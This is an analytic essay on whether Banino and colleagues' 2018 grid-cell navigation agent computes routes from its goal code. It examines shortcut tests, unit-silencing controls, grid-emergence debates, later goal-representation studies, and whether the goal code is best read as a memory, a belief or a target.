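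Results on whether grid-like units reappear are mixed. In his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *On the Emergence of Biologically-Plausible Representation in Recurrent Neural Networks for Navigation*, Zeeuwe (2019) trained simplified versions of the networks of Banino and colleagues and of Cueva and Wei. None of his experiments produced the typical range of entorhinal-like units. In his version of the 2018 network, most units resembled head-direction cells, and training soon got stuck at a poor solution, which he attributes to problems with the network's initial state. He concludes that whether such units emerge depends heavily on the network and the training procedure. Because he simplified the model, his result does not show that the original finding was wrong.

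Li, Deng and Wang (2020) had more success in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*. With suitable training settings, they obtained grid-like units in networks that navigate by vision alone and in networks that combine vision with path integration. Neither outcome bears directly on the replacement test, which depends on how a policy network uses the codes it receives.

Some later agents do navigate to goals using related inputs. *EDEN* (2025) trains policies by reinforcement learning on grid-cell activity in two simulators, MiniWorld and Gazebo. In MiniWorld, agents with this input outperformed agents given raw or processed camera images. In Gazebo, where all the agents also had laser distance measurements, an agent with processed images learned fastest, but the grid-cell agent reached a similar success rate after a million training steps. The evaluation measures reward, success rate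 and the number of steps to the goal, but does not test what happens when someone changes an agent's goal.

*One-shot learning of paired association navigation with biologically plausible schemas* (2021) describes an agent that receives place-cell activity. After reinforcement learning, some of its units became steadily more active as it approached the goal, and the paper concludes that it had learned a form of vector-based navigation similar to that of Banino and colleagues' 2018 agent. The paper leaves open whether silencing those units would impair the agent. It points out that Banino and colleagues supplied the goal's grid code as an extra input, although nobody has observed "goal grid cells" in an animal. If that is right, the input they replaced has no known biological counterpart, so the same experiment cannot yet be tried in animals.

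## Was the goal code manipulated when the agent took shortcuts?

In the shortcut tests, Banino and colleagues changed which doors were open but did not manipulate the goal code. The agent stored a true code when it reached the goal, and the goal stayed where it was.

The shortcut tests changed nothing inside the agent, including its goal code. They compared the routes that agents with different position codes took. These tests are easy to confuse with the replacement experiment because both support the argument that the agent navigates by vectors. Nautilus' *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells* (2018) quotes Banino calling the work "a proof of principle that grid cells are used for taking shortcuts".

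### The linear sunburst maze

One of the two test mazes is a straightened version of a maze that the psychologist Edward Tolman built for rats. It measures 13 by 13 cells, or about 3.2 m a side at the scale of the team's other mazes. Five evenly spaced corridors lie between the start and the goal, each with a door at the end nearer the start. The start and goal locations never change, and the agent always starts facing north.

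At the start of an episode only door 5 is open, so the agent has to take a roundabout route. When it first reaches the goal, the copying rule stores the goal code and the program returns the agent to its starting position. All five doors then open for the rest of the episode, so the agent can take a shortcut or use the old route again.

The team froze the weights of agents trained in the goal-doors maze, the multi-room maze whose doors open and close at random, and ran each agent for 100 episodes of the usual length. The grid-cell agent strongly preferred the doors that gave a direct route to the goal. It averaged 124.1 points, or about 12 arrivals per episode, compared with 60.9 for the place-cell agent and 59.7 for the plain reinforcement learner. The effect sizes were 1.46 and 1.51, meaning the averages differed by about one and a half times the typical variation between episodes.

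These scores are weaker evidence about shortcuts than they look, because the comparison agents were already much worse at the task they had trained on. In the goal-doors maze, where the agents trained, the grid-cell agent averaged 284.30 points, the place-cell agent 90.53 and the plain learner 48.69. The grid-cell agent scored about three times as much as the place-cell agent there, but only twice as much in the sunburst maze. General skill at finding goals among walls could account for its entire lead in the sunburst maze.

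The grid-cell agent's choice of doors is more direct evidence. Banino and colleagues report that the comparison agents did not reliably use the shortcuts, but for this maze they plot door choices only for the grid-cell agent. They also do not say whether the plot covers only the first journey after the doors opened or later ones too. An agent that computes a route from the goal's position should choose well on the first journey, but one that tried several doors and then kept to the quickest would also end up preferring the direct routes. Although the grid-cell agent's weights were frozen, its recurrent memory could still have carried information from one journey to the next.

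### Tolman's rats

The original maze is famous as evidence that rats have a cognitive map, an internal representation of where places lie relative to one another. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes the experiment, which Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish published in 1946. Rats learned to cross a round table and follow a path with several right-angled turns to food. After five complete runs, the experimenters blocked this path and added 18 new ones that fanned out from the table. One of them led almost straight to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took that path, and 9 took the next most popular one.

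Other researchers have rarely obtained this result. Duvelle and Grieves reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original. Subjects chose the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments, preferred a path right next to the blocked one in 32%, and had no clear preference in 26%. The review concludes that the maze alone is poor evidence for map-based navigation.

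Tolman's rats could also have found the right path simply by walking towards the lamp behind the food, which was the only light in the room. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, repeated the experiment with people in virtual mazes. Participants did not choose the corridor that led most directly to the goal when there was no distinctive cue near it.

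This record weakens the comparison between the agent and animals. Banino and colleagues describe the use of novel shortcuts as a core feature of mammalian spatial behaviour, but most mammals tested in this maze have not taken them. The tasks also differed, because the rats had lost their old route and made a single choice, whereas the agent could still use door 5 and made many journeys. The agent had also trained for a billion steps in mazes with changing doors.

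### The double-E maze

Banino and colleagues designed their other maze to test whether an agent would cross ground it had never visited. The maze is 12 by 13 cells, with a central room and three corridors on each side. The goal is at the bottom left or bottom right, chosen at random for each episode.

The agents trained for a billion steps in the same maze used for the test. Throughout training, the bottom corridor on each side, the shortest way to a goal on that side, was closed at both ends, so the agents could neither enter it nor see inside. The program opened one of the other two corridors on each side at random and repeated the random selection whenever the agent reached the goal. In the test, the weights were frozen, and all the corridors opened after the agent first reached the goal.

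During training, the grid-cell and place-cell agents did about equally well (effect size 0.27), and both did far better than the plain learner. Once the bottom corridors opened, the grid-cell agent used the shortcut, while the place-cell agent kept to the longer routes it had learned. The grid-cell agent then scored clearly higher (effect size 1.89). For this maze, the team plots both agents' corridor choices, which show the difference in behaviour directly.

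This is the better of the two tests. The place-cell agent had shown that it could find the goal in this maze, and it received its true position at every step. Its failure to use the shortcut therefore wasn't due to a general inability to navigate or to not knowing where it was.

### What the shortcuts add, and what they leave open

An agent could return to a goal by repeating a learned route, with each place prompting the next move. In the sunburst maze, such an agent would keep using door 5, because that route still worked. In the double-E maze, it would have no learned moves for the inside of the bottom corridor. The grid-cell agent's shortcuts suggest that its behaviour depends on where the goal is, and not only on the routes it has learned.

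The replacement experiment took place in an open arena, where a straight path to the goal was always open. The shortcut tests added walls, and the agent changed its path while the goal stayed the same.

These tests do not show whether the goal code is a memory of where the agent last found the goal, a belief about where the goal is now, or a target that the agent is trying to reach. On all three readings, the agent should take the shortest way to the same place, because the remembered place, the believed place and the target are all where the goal really is. The agent's choice of door therefore cannot show which reading is right.

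The tests also provide only indirect evidence of a vector calculation. *AI Mimics Brain Codes for Navigation*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Francesco Savelli and James Knierim that Portside reprinted, treats the shortcuts as support for the idea that grid cells allow such calculations. It adds that the team inferred the calculations from correlations and could not manipulate them directly. The replacement experiment manipulated one input to the supposed calculation, but nobody did the same in a maze where a shortcut had opened.

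### Other explanations for the shortcuts

Comparing the agents can rule out some other explanations for the shortcuts. All three types of agent saw the same mazes through the same kind of image network, so nothing they shared can by itself explain why only one type took a shortcut. This argument is stronger for the double-E maze, where the place-cell agent had done about as well as the grid-cell agent before the shortcut opened.

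Agents trained in the goal-doors maze had practice with changing doors. They had a strong incentive to try whatever was open, and newly opened doors were common. The double-E maze gave similar practice with its upper corridors. The place-cell agent had the same practice but did not take the shortcut, so practice alone was not enough. It may still have been necessary, since the team did not test a grid-cell agent trained only with fixed doors. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a maze in which a wall across a shortcut is open with probability *p* at the start of each episode. Training grid-cell agents in this maze at several values of *p*, including zero, would show how much practice they need.

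The multi-room mazes had the same kind of distant buildings as the square arena. In the sunburst maze, the start and the goal never move, so an agent could remember one compass direction during an episode and pick the door that best matched it. This explanation is even more plausible for the double-E maze, where the goal had only two possible positions in all of training, so the goal code could have worked as a simple sign for left or right. The team reports testing the agent without the buildings only in the square arena. The comparison agents' failures show that a view of the buildings is not enough by itself, but they don't rule out an agent that combines the buildings with its position codes.

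Agents trained in the goal-doors maze had learned to approach a visible red object. If opening a door in the sunburst maze brought the object into view, the agent could have walked towards it, much as Tolman's rats could have walked towards the lamp. The other agents had learned to seek the same object but failed in the sunburst maze, which suggests that seeing the goal does not fully explain the shortcuts. This evidence is weak, though, because those agents were worse navigators from the start. The team does not say whether the goal in the double-E maze was visible in the same way. Hiding the goal in both mazes would have removed the doubt.

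The remaining alternative is that the agent knows the direction of the goal but doesn't plan a route, and only heads for the goal while avoiding walls. Engineers call one family of rules for doing this Bug algorithms. As *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes them, the agent turns towards the goal, walks until it hits a wall, then follows the wall in one direction or the other. An agent like this will take a new shortcut without noticing that anything has changed, because it was already heading that way and a door no longer blocks it.

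The comparison agents' failures do not exclude this rule, because those agents may have lacked a good estimate of the goal's direction. Banino and colleagues themselves propose something close to it, concluding that the agent combines vector-based navigation with "a path-based barrier avoidance strategy". The disagreement is about how much information the agent has about the walls before it reaches them.

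The agent's behaviour with the shortcut closed would help to settle whether it follows the simple rule or knows the layout. An agent that follows the rule should keep walking up to the closed bottom corridor before turning aside, whereas one that knows the layout should go straight to a corridor that might be open. The team does not report how often the agent made such detours, or any comparison with a rule-based agent. Other researchers have made that comparison. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, a Bug algorithm that always knew the better way to turn at a wall scored 46% on a measure that combines success with path length, considerably less than a trained agent without vision. *Home Run* (2022) compares its agent with a greedy, wall-following one on journeys home where a shortcut door is sometimes open.

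### Why grid codes could allow shortcuts through unvisited places

*REMI* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2025), a later model, gives a theoretical reason why planning with grid codes might work in unfamiliar areas. It starts from a limitation of planning with place cells. One influential theory holds that place cells encode which places tend to follow which, so an animal can find a path by linking these steps. Under this theory, the animal can only link places it has visited, so it cannot plan a route through an unexplored corridor.

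Grid codes change in a regular way with movement. A 10 cm step east shifts a module's phases by the same amount wherever the animal is, so a rule learned in one part of a room also holds in parts the animal has never entered. Wang and colleagues propose that place cells help recall the goal's grid code from sights and smells, and that planning uses only grid codes.

Their method is simpler than finding the one displacement that fits every module. Each module makes its own estimate of the displacement, always choosing the shortest one that matches its phase difference, and the planner takes the average:

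d̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓᵢ Δφᵢ / 2π

Here *m* is the number of modules, ℓᵢ is the spacing of module *i*, and Δφᵢ is its phase difference, an angle between −π and π. Modules with small spacings can point the wrong way when the goal is far off. For example, if the goal is 70 cm ahead and the six spacings are 30, 50, 80, 130, 220 and 360 cm, the modules give estimates of 10, 20, −10, −60, 70 and 70 cm. The average is about 17 cm, which is much too short but in the right direction. The planner recalculates after each step, and once the goal is less than 15 cm away, all six modules give the true distance.

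Wang and colleagues then trained a recurrent network to plan. Like the policy network of the 2018 agent, it receives the current grid code and the goal's grid code at every step. It produces speeds and directions that move the current code towards the goal's. The researchers trained it only on pairs of places within one second's travel of each other, but it could plan paths to places 10 or 20 seconds away. These paths cut across the winding ones they had used to pick the start and end points.

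In light of the model, the double-E result may have arisen because place cells with fields inside the closed corridor would have been almost silent during training, giving the place-cell agent's policy network little chance to learn what their activity meant. Grid-like units that are active in the corridor are also active elsewhere, where the policy network could have learned to use them. This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and neither team tested it.

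The model makes it plausible that an agent could steer through a corridor it had never visited, but it does not explain how the agent chose an open corridor over a closed one. Wang and colleagues list the lack of boundary avoidance among the model's limitations, so their planner would head for a closed door as readily as an open one. They also trained the model's grid cells to match a prescribed pattern, and they restrict their claims to distances similar to the size of the environment.

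### Combining a fake goal code with an open door

Banino and colleagues do not report replacing the goal code at the moment a shortcut opens. A next experiment could do this in the sunburst maze. The agent would first reach the goal through door 5. The experimenters would then open all the doors and give the policy network a fake goal code from a visited point on the far side. The best door for reaching that point would be neither door 5 nor the best door for the real goal. They would record the first door the agent used and where it went afterwards.

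| What the agent does | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Takes the direct door to the fake location | The goal code sets the destination, and the agent can find a new route to it |
| Takes the direct door to the real goal | Recurrent memory or the sight of the goal outweighs the goal code |
| Takes door 5, then goes to the fake location | The goal code sets the destination, but the agent prefers a familiar route |
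| Takes door 5, then goes to the real goal | The agent repeats its earlier journey despite the new code |
| Stops at a wall in line with the fake location | The agent follows the code's direction but cannot get around the wall |

The first outcome seems the most likely, because the agent learned to reach goals in many places in the goal-doors maze while the doors kept changing, and it followed a fake code in the arena without difficulty. This outcome would be the first direct evidence that the goal code controls the choice of a shortcut. But the wall-following rule could also produce it, so the experimenters would need to repeat the test with the direct door closed and see whether the agent walked up to that door.

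The real goal would have to be invisible, since otherwise the agent could turn towards it because it saw the goal rather than remembered it. The experimenters would also have to switch off the copying rule to keep the fake code in place. Two more conditions would make the result easier to interpret: a true code with all the doors open, which repeats the original test, and a fake code with only door 5 open. If the agent reached the fake location with only door 5 open but failed to use the direct door when it opened, its difficulty would be in finding the new route, not in accepting the new destination.

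## Does the result depend on the code being grid-like?

The replacement experiment shows that a stored goal code steers the agent. It cannot show whether this depends on the code being grid-like, because the true and fake codes came from the same layer and had the same form. Other experiments varied the form. Banino and colleagues silenced grid-like units in the goal code and also trained agents on place-cell codes, and in 2026 other researchers trained navigation agents on goal codes with no spatial structure. Agents learned to use stored codes of very different forms. Banino and colleagues' 2018 agent scored best with codes from its position layer, but it is uncertain how much of that advantage came from the grid-like units.

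### Silencing the grid-like units

For this test the team trained an agent with a random 20% of its goal code masked. They then silenced 25% of the goal code, which is 64 of its 256 units, and left the current code whole. Banino and colleagues report average scores over 100 episodes for three choices of units:

| Silenced units | Average score |
|---|---|
| The 64 most grid-like | 126.1 |
| 64 chosen at random | 152.5 |
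| 64 patchy, non-grid units | 151.7 |

Patchy units, like grid-like units, are active in 3 to 13 separate spots, but their spots do not form a lattice. They made up 174 of the layer's 256 units. Silencing a different set of 64 patchy units in each episode gave similar results.

Silencing the most grid-like units lowered the agent's score by about 26 points more than silencing other units did, a difference of between two and three arrivals per episode. It also made the distance to the goal harder to decode from the policy network. The correlation between decoded and true distance was 0.38, compared with 0.45 after random silencing. The supplement has no equivalent figure for direction, which matters more for steering.

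Both results are in the direction the theory predicts, but the difference in score is small (effect size 0.38). The team thinks this is because the agent had trained with incomplete goal codes, which gave it a chance to become robust to missing units. Without that training, the team expects that silencing part of the code would have been catastrophic. Animals typically have no comparable training before a brain lesion.

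This may explain why the agent still functioned, but it does not explain why the choice of units mattered so little. If anything, the training prepared the agent better for random silencing than for losing the grid-like units. If about 21% of this agent's units were grid-like, as in the team's other measurements, there were about 55 of them, and the random masking would typically have hidden about 11 at a time. The test silenced them all at once. By contrast, when the team silenced 64 patchy units, 110 others of the same kind kept working. Some of the 26 points may therefore reflect the loss of a whole group of similar units, whatever that group encoded. Silencing another whole group of similar size would have been a better control.

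The published confidence interval for the effect size, 0.34 to 0.42, also looks too narrow. The supplement's formula for the error has two terms, and the published interval matches the second term alone. With both terms and 100 episodes per condition, the interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.66. That still excludes zero, but it covers only the variation between episodes, not between separately trained agents.

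Most of the goal code's benefit seems to have disappeared whichever units the team silenced. The agent trained without any goal code averaged about 123 points, and the full agent scored 289. When the team silenced the most grid-like quarter of the code in the agent trained with masking, it scored almost the same as the agent without a goal code. Silencing any other quarter left it only about 30 points above that level, so the lower score without the most grid-like units doesn't show that they carry nearly all the useful information. The supplement gives no score for the agent trained with masking when its goal code was complete, so the size of the total drop is uncertain.

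### Agents with place-cell codes

The place-cell agents also stored a code on reaching the goal and received it as an input afterwards, so storing a goal code is not unique to grid codes. The team built three versions of the place-cell agent for the open arena. In one, all the place fields had the same width, a standard deviation of 7.5 cm, which was the best of the three widths tested. The other two had fields of three sizes, matched to the patches of activity in the grid-like units.

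| Agent | Average score in the open arena |
|---|---|
| Grid-cell agent | 289 |
| Place-cell agent, fields of one size | 238 |
| Place-cell agent, 256 cells with fields of three sizes | 225 |
| Place-cell agent, 660 cells with fields of three sizes | 212 |
| Grid-cell agent trained without a goal code | 123 |

All three place-cell agents scored far above the version without a goal code, so they probably made good use of their stored codes. The team does not report giving any of them a fake goal code. An agent given one would probably have gone to the fake location, since each ordinary episode had a new goal that the agent had to return to.

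The grid-cell agent's lead over the three place-cell agents is still evidence that the form of the code matters. The effect sizes were 1.80, 3.52 and 3.93, much larger than the effect of silencing grid-like units. The grid-cell agent led even though it had to estimate its position, while the place-cell agents received their true position.

The version with 660 cells is the most informative control. The team counted 660 separate patches of activity in the grid-like units and gave the place-cell agent one cell for each, with the same mix of sizes. Its code had about as many patches as the grid-like units, but each cell had a single patch instead of a lattice of them, and this version scored lowest of the three.

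But place-cell codes differ from the position layer's codes in more than the lattice. A place field with a standard deviation of 7.5 cm covers about 1% of the arena's floor, so few cells are active at any one spot, and two spots half a metre apart share almost no active cells. In the position layer, most units are active in several places. The grid-cell agent might have scored better mainly because its code was spread over many units, rather than because of the lattice. To separate these explanations, the team could have trained an agent on the position layer's patchy units alone.

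The place-cell prediction agent comes closer to isolating the effect of the code's form. Like the grid-cell agent, it had to estimate its position. Its policy network received the position network's predictions of place-cell and head-direction activity, for the current moment and for the last arrival at the goal. The position network computes these predictions from its linear layer, so they can't contain any position information that isn't in that layer. This agent did substantially worse than the grid-cell agent in the multi-room mazes. Accurate position information is evidently not enough, and the policy network learns more easily from some forms of it than from others.

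The grid-cell agent's advantage also varied with the task. In a multi-room maze without changing doors, the place-cell agent scored about three quarters as much as the grid-cell agent (258.76 points against 346.50). In the goal-doors maze, it scored about a third as much. When the team moved trained agents to a larger maze, the grid-cell agent averaged 366.5. The place-cell agent averaged 175.7, less than the 219.4 of the plain reinforcement learner, which had no position code.

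### Why grid-like units appear

Researchers also dispute why trained networks develop grid-like units. The answer would not change what the agent did with a fake goal code, but it affects what the presence of these units implies. Banino and colleagues wrote that they "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". If path integration required grid-like units, a network that tracks position well would have to rely on them, but if the units come from incidental training choices, the network might track position mainly with other units.

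In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued that design choices are responsible for grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks to integrate paths, varying the type of network, the training settings and the form of the target. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units. This was even though the search concentrated on settings that had produced grids before, and they counted a network as possibly having grid cells if a single unit had a gridness score above 0.8.

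The form of the training target mattered most. Networks developed no grids when they were trained to predict coordinates or the activity of place cells with simple bump-shaped fields. Grids appeared when each bump had a ring of suppression around it, but only with particular versions of this shape. Real place fields lack such a ring. The bump width determined the grid spacing, and almost every network developed only one spacing.

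The 2018 network doesn't fit neatly with either side's account. It had simple bump-shaped targets and several spacings, but it produced grid-like units only with dropout, and Schaeffer and colleagues also found no grids in that kind of network without it. They cite earlier criticism that its hexagonal patterns are indistinguishable from low-pass filtered noise, meaning random patterns smoothed until only patches remain. If that criticism is right, "the most grid-like units" in the silencing test included units whose random patches happened to line up.

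The main defence came from Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, whose *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* explains hexagonal grids by pattern formation, which requires non-negative activity and targets with a suppressed surround. In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, they replied that grids appear robustly when this theory predicts them and are absent when it does not. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that researchers insert the grid-like tuning into these models by means unrelated to path integration.

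Both sides agree that training on path integration is not enough to produce grids, but they disagree about whether the extra conditions are natural. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* compared two critical assumptions of the unified theory with recordings of place cells and found that neither is likely to hold in the brain. This is evidence against the theory as an account of grid cells in animals, but not in trained networks.

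Later work further weakens the link between grids and path integration. The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) is favourable to a combined explanation, in which the need to encode position efficiently produces hexagonal grids and path integration aligns their axes. But the network in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* integrates paths without any grid cells, and *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a network that develops grid-like units without any explicit signal about its own motion.

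### Which units carry the position

A network can also develop grid-like units but rely on other units to track position. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) trained a 4,096-unit network of the kind Sorscher's group designed to integrate paths in three environments. They then removed units and measured how accurately the network still tracked position.

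Removing the units with the highest gridness scores did about as much damage as removing units at random. The network depended much more on 604 units that mostly resembled band cells, which are active in parallel stripes. Only 56 of these were also among the 604 units with the highest gridness scores, compared with about 89 expected by chance. Their joint activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A code that repeats in two directions naturally has this shape, because moving one full period in either direction returns the activity to where it started. Removing 200 of these units broke up the torus, and the network lost almost all its ability to integrate paths.

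Schøyen and colleagues studied path integration rather than travel to a goal, and their network had different targets from the 2018 one. Their result still suggests a problem with the silencing test, which selected units by their gridness scores. Computing a vector from phase differences requires units whose activity repeats at regular intervals. Stripes repeat along one direction, so several sets of stripes at different angles could support the calculation without any single unit passing the test for a lattice. The 2018 team may therefore have silenced the wrong units to test its theory, leaving active some that carried periodic information. If so, the small effect would underestimate how much the agent depends on that information.

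### Goal codes with no spatial structure

In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues varied only the goal code. They trained agents offline, meaning the agents learned from a fixed set of recorded movements and did not explore for themselves. Most of their tests used antmaze-large, in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk to a given goal in a large maze.

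They started from a kind of goal code that describes a place by how far it is from a set of landmarks:

φ(g) = [d(a₁, g), …, d(a_K, g)]

Here d(aᵢ, g) is the length of the shortest route from landmark *i* to the goal *g*, and *K* is 256 in this maze. Agents usually have to learn an approximation of these distances. The researchers had the maze's layout, so they could also compute the exact distances. For a third version, they gave each cell of the maze its own list of 256 random numbers. This random code identifies the goal's cell but contains no information about where that cell is.

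The agents did equally well with all three codes, reaching the goal in 32.2% of attempts with learned codes, 30.0% with exact codes and 31.9% with random codes. These differences are well within the variation between training runs. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the agents take from the goal code "little more than its identity".

They also damaged the exact code in steps by adding noise to the distances. In one version, nearby goals kept their order almost perfectly while the order of distant goals was partly reversed. Success fell by only 6.4 percentage points with one learning algorithm and 5.1 with another. Across all sixteen combinations of noise and algorithm, no change exceeded 7.6 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

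Comparisons of exact and learned codes gave less uniform results in other mazes. Of nine comparisons, six showed no clear difference, two favoured the exact code and one favoured the learned code. The largest difference was 19.5 points in favour of the exact code, for a simple point-like agent in a medium maze. In antmaze-large, the intervals are wide enough that the difference could exceed five points, the tolerance the researchers set in advance.

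Codes for the agent's own position made a much larger difference. The researchers added the same kinds of code to the agent's observation of its current state:

| What the agent received in antmaze-large | Success |
|---|---|
| Exact distance code for the goal | 30.0% |
| Random code for the goal | 31.9% |
| Exact distance code added for the agent's position | 64.7% |
| Random code added for the agent's position | About 71.5% |
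| Learned goal code, with wave features added for the agent's position | 83.9% |

The wave features are sines and cosines of the agent's coordinates, each rising and falling in stripes across the maze. The best features had the longest wavelength tested, about eight maze cells. The researchers suggest that long waves give nearby positions similar codes and distant positions different ones. They ruled out several other explanations, such as the network's larger size, but they do not know exactly why a more distinctive position code helps.

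The agents did benefit from the geometry of the goal code in one condition. Normally the network received the state and the goal code joined in one long list. When the researchers instead connected them by cross-attention, a mechanism that lets the current state determine which parts of the goal code to draw on, success with exact codes rose from 30.0% to 63.2%. With learned codes it rose only to 36.1%. The agents could therefore use accurate distances, but only with a network suited to extracting them. Even in this condition, the attention concentrated on landmarks near the goal and did not trace the shortest route.

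### What this means for the replacement experiment

In a study by Sakib and colleagues, a trained agent received a different random code for each goal and had some success in reaching it. The study did not replace codes in the middle of a journey, but replacing the code for one cell with the code for another would probably redirect the agent, even though neither code contains any geometry. Such redirection shows that the agent distinguishes between codes and has learned where to go for each one, but not that it computes a distance or direction from the code's structure.

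The main difference from the 2018 experiment is that Sakib and colleagues trained separate agents on each kind of code. Their agents had a million training steps to learn what each random code meant. An agent trained on grid-like codes would presumably fail if given a random list of numbers. The study shows that an agent can learn to navigate without geometry in its goal code, but not that an agent with a geometric code ignores the geometry.

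The September study also represented the goal as a list of distances and the agent's position as a set of coordinates and joint angles, so the network could not find a direction by subtracting one from the other. The 2018 agent's two codes came from the same layer and could be compared unit by unit. Its arena had no inner walls, so the direction found by comparing them was always the right way to go. Both differences make it more plausible that the 2018 agent used the geometry of its codes.

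It also matters that the random codes covered only 736 cells of a single maze, few enough for the network to learn a response to each. A random code gives an agent no help with a place that never appeared in training, so it cannot explain the shortcut through an unvisited corridor unless the agent treated the goal code as a simple sign for left or right. The replacement took place in the square arena, where the agent had covered nearly all the floor.

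The September study also suggests another reading of the place-cell comparisons. When Banino and colleagues gave an agent place-cell codes, they changed the form of the current code and the goal code at the same time. If the form of the current code matters more, as it did in antmaze-large, the grid-cell agent's advantage may come mostly from having a good code for its own position. The goal code could then have done little more than identify the goal. An agent with the usual current code and a random goal code for each small patch of floor would test this. If it scored close to 289, the goal code would not need to be grid-like in the arena.

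### Agents that receive a direction

A study from October 2026 gave its agents the geometry directly. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used one network to encode both the agent's position and the goal, and subtracted one code from the other:

v = ψ(g) − ψ(s)

Here ψ(s) is the code for the agent's current position (or the object's position, in tasks where a robot moves an object), and ψ(g) is the code for the goal. The policy receives the length and direction of *v* instead of the goal's raw coordinates. In the 2018 agent, the policy network would have had to learn to compare the two codes itself.

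The new agents had higher average success than agents with raw coordinates on seven of nine navigation and manipulation tasks. On one task, pushing a cylinder to a nearby target, success rose from 4.4% to 55.4%. A larger network with raw coordinates reached only 4.7%, so the gain from the extra inputs was not just due to a bigger network.

Swaminathan and colleagues then changed the direction inside a trained agent while leaving the distance unchanged. In a U-shaped maze, success was 45.8% with the learned direction and 0.2% with the direction reversed. In a task where a robot pushes a puck, reversal cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%. Zero or sideways directions also seriously harmed performance. These agents clearly depend on the direction they receive. This is partly by design, since direction and distance are the only information the policy receives about the goal.

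Another test gives better evidence that the agents respond to the geometry. The researchers replaced the final goal with a point halfway along the shortest route to it. The agent moved in much the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.789 between the old and new movements (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). For a point equally far away but off the route, the average was −0.072. An agent that had learned an unrelated response to each code would not be expected to move similarly for two targets on the same route.

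The study's results match the conclusion of Sakib and colleagues that more accurate distances do not by themselves improve control. In a U-shaped maze, distances between the new agents' codes correlated at 0.756 with the true route lengths, compared with 0.471 for the agents with raw coordinates. Both groups had nearly identical success over the course of training, at 0.847 and 0.846. Geometry in a code helps only if the policy can use it, and the 2018 results do not establish how far the grid-cell agent's policy network learned to use it.

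One way to find out would be to train the 2018 agent with goals in only part of the arena. The agent could still walk through the rest, so its position layer would produce ordinary codes there, but none of them would have served as a goal code. The experimenters would then give it the code for a spot deep in the goal-free part as a fake goal. If the agent works out the displacement between its current code and the goal code, it should go straight to that spot. If it only learned where each training goal code leads, it should go astray or stop at the edge of the region that had goals.

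## Did the replacement change a memory, a belief or a target?

Let *p* be the location of the real goal and *q* the location that the fake goal code came from. After the replacement, the agent went to *q*. There are at least three ways to describe what the team changed.

| Reading | True goal code | Fake goal code | What the replacement did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | "I found the goal at *p*" | "I found the goal at *q*" | Gave the agent a false record |
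| Belief | "The goal is at *p*" | "The goal is at *q*" | Gave the agent a false belief |
| Target | "Go to *p*" | "Go to *q*" | Gave the agent a new destination |

The agent has no language, so the sentences are only a way to write down the readings. With the fake code, the first two are false. The third is an instruction, which cannot be false, so if the code was a target, the agent made no mistake when it went to *q*.

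These readings all concern the goal. The current code contains the agent's estimate of its own location, which the team did not change. An error in that estimate would have had a different effect. If the current code had placed the agent a metre too far west, and nothing the agent saw corrected this, it would have stopped a metre east of the goal.

But both codes come from the same layer, so the same 256 numbers can represent the agent's location in one input and a fact or instruction about the goal in the other. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) separates the content of a state from the attitude the system has towards it. For example, believing that an earthquake has happened and having an earthquake as a goal are different attitudes towards the same content. The content of the goal code is, roughly, a place. We can't identify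 the attitude from the numbers alone, so the evidence has to come from how the code gets into the agent and what the policy network does with it.

Banino and colleagues use wording that fits all three readings. They write about comparing current activity with that of a "remembered goal", about a "newly specified location", and about the agent "circling the absent goal". They do not analyse the code as a belief or a desire, and the philosophical work on those states discussed below does not mention their agent. Applying that work to the agent is analysis, not an experimental finding.

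### Direction of fit

Many philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by what should change when the mind and the world disagree. The best-known illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the list, whereas if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper should change what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's list and a desire is like the shopper's, which philosophers now call a difference in direction of fit.

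In John Searle's version, as Kissine (2007) explains it, an unsatisfied belief is the fault of the mind, which has failed to fit the world, while an unsatisfied desire or intention is the fault of the world, at least from the point of view of the person who has it.

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, distinguished beliefs from desires by what they tend to do. A belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to persist and disposes the person to make things as desired. This account is the easiest to apply to a machine because it refers only to causes and effects, but it has exceptions. People can hold on to a belief against plain evidence, and they can stop wanting something once they know they will never get it. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) discusses a standard objection to Smith's analysis and argues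 that the difference is normative, meaning that it concerns what ought to change rather than what usually does. Applying a normative test to an artificial agent requires a standard of correctness, and the obvious candidate is whatever earned reward during training.

### The code as a memory

The origin of the goal code supports reading it as a memory. The code is a copy of activity at the moment the agent reached the goal, and it even preserves the direction the agent was facing, which doesn't help it find the goal again. Neither a target nor a belief about where the goal is now would need to include that direction.

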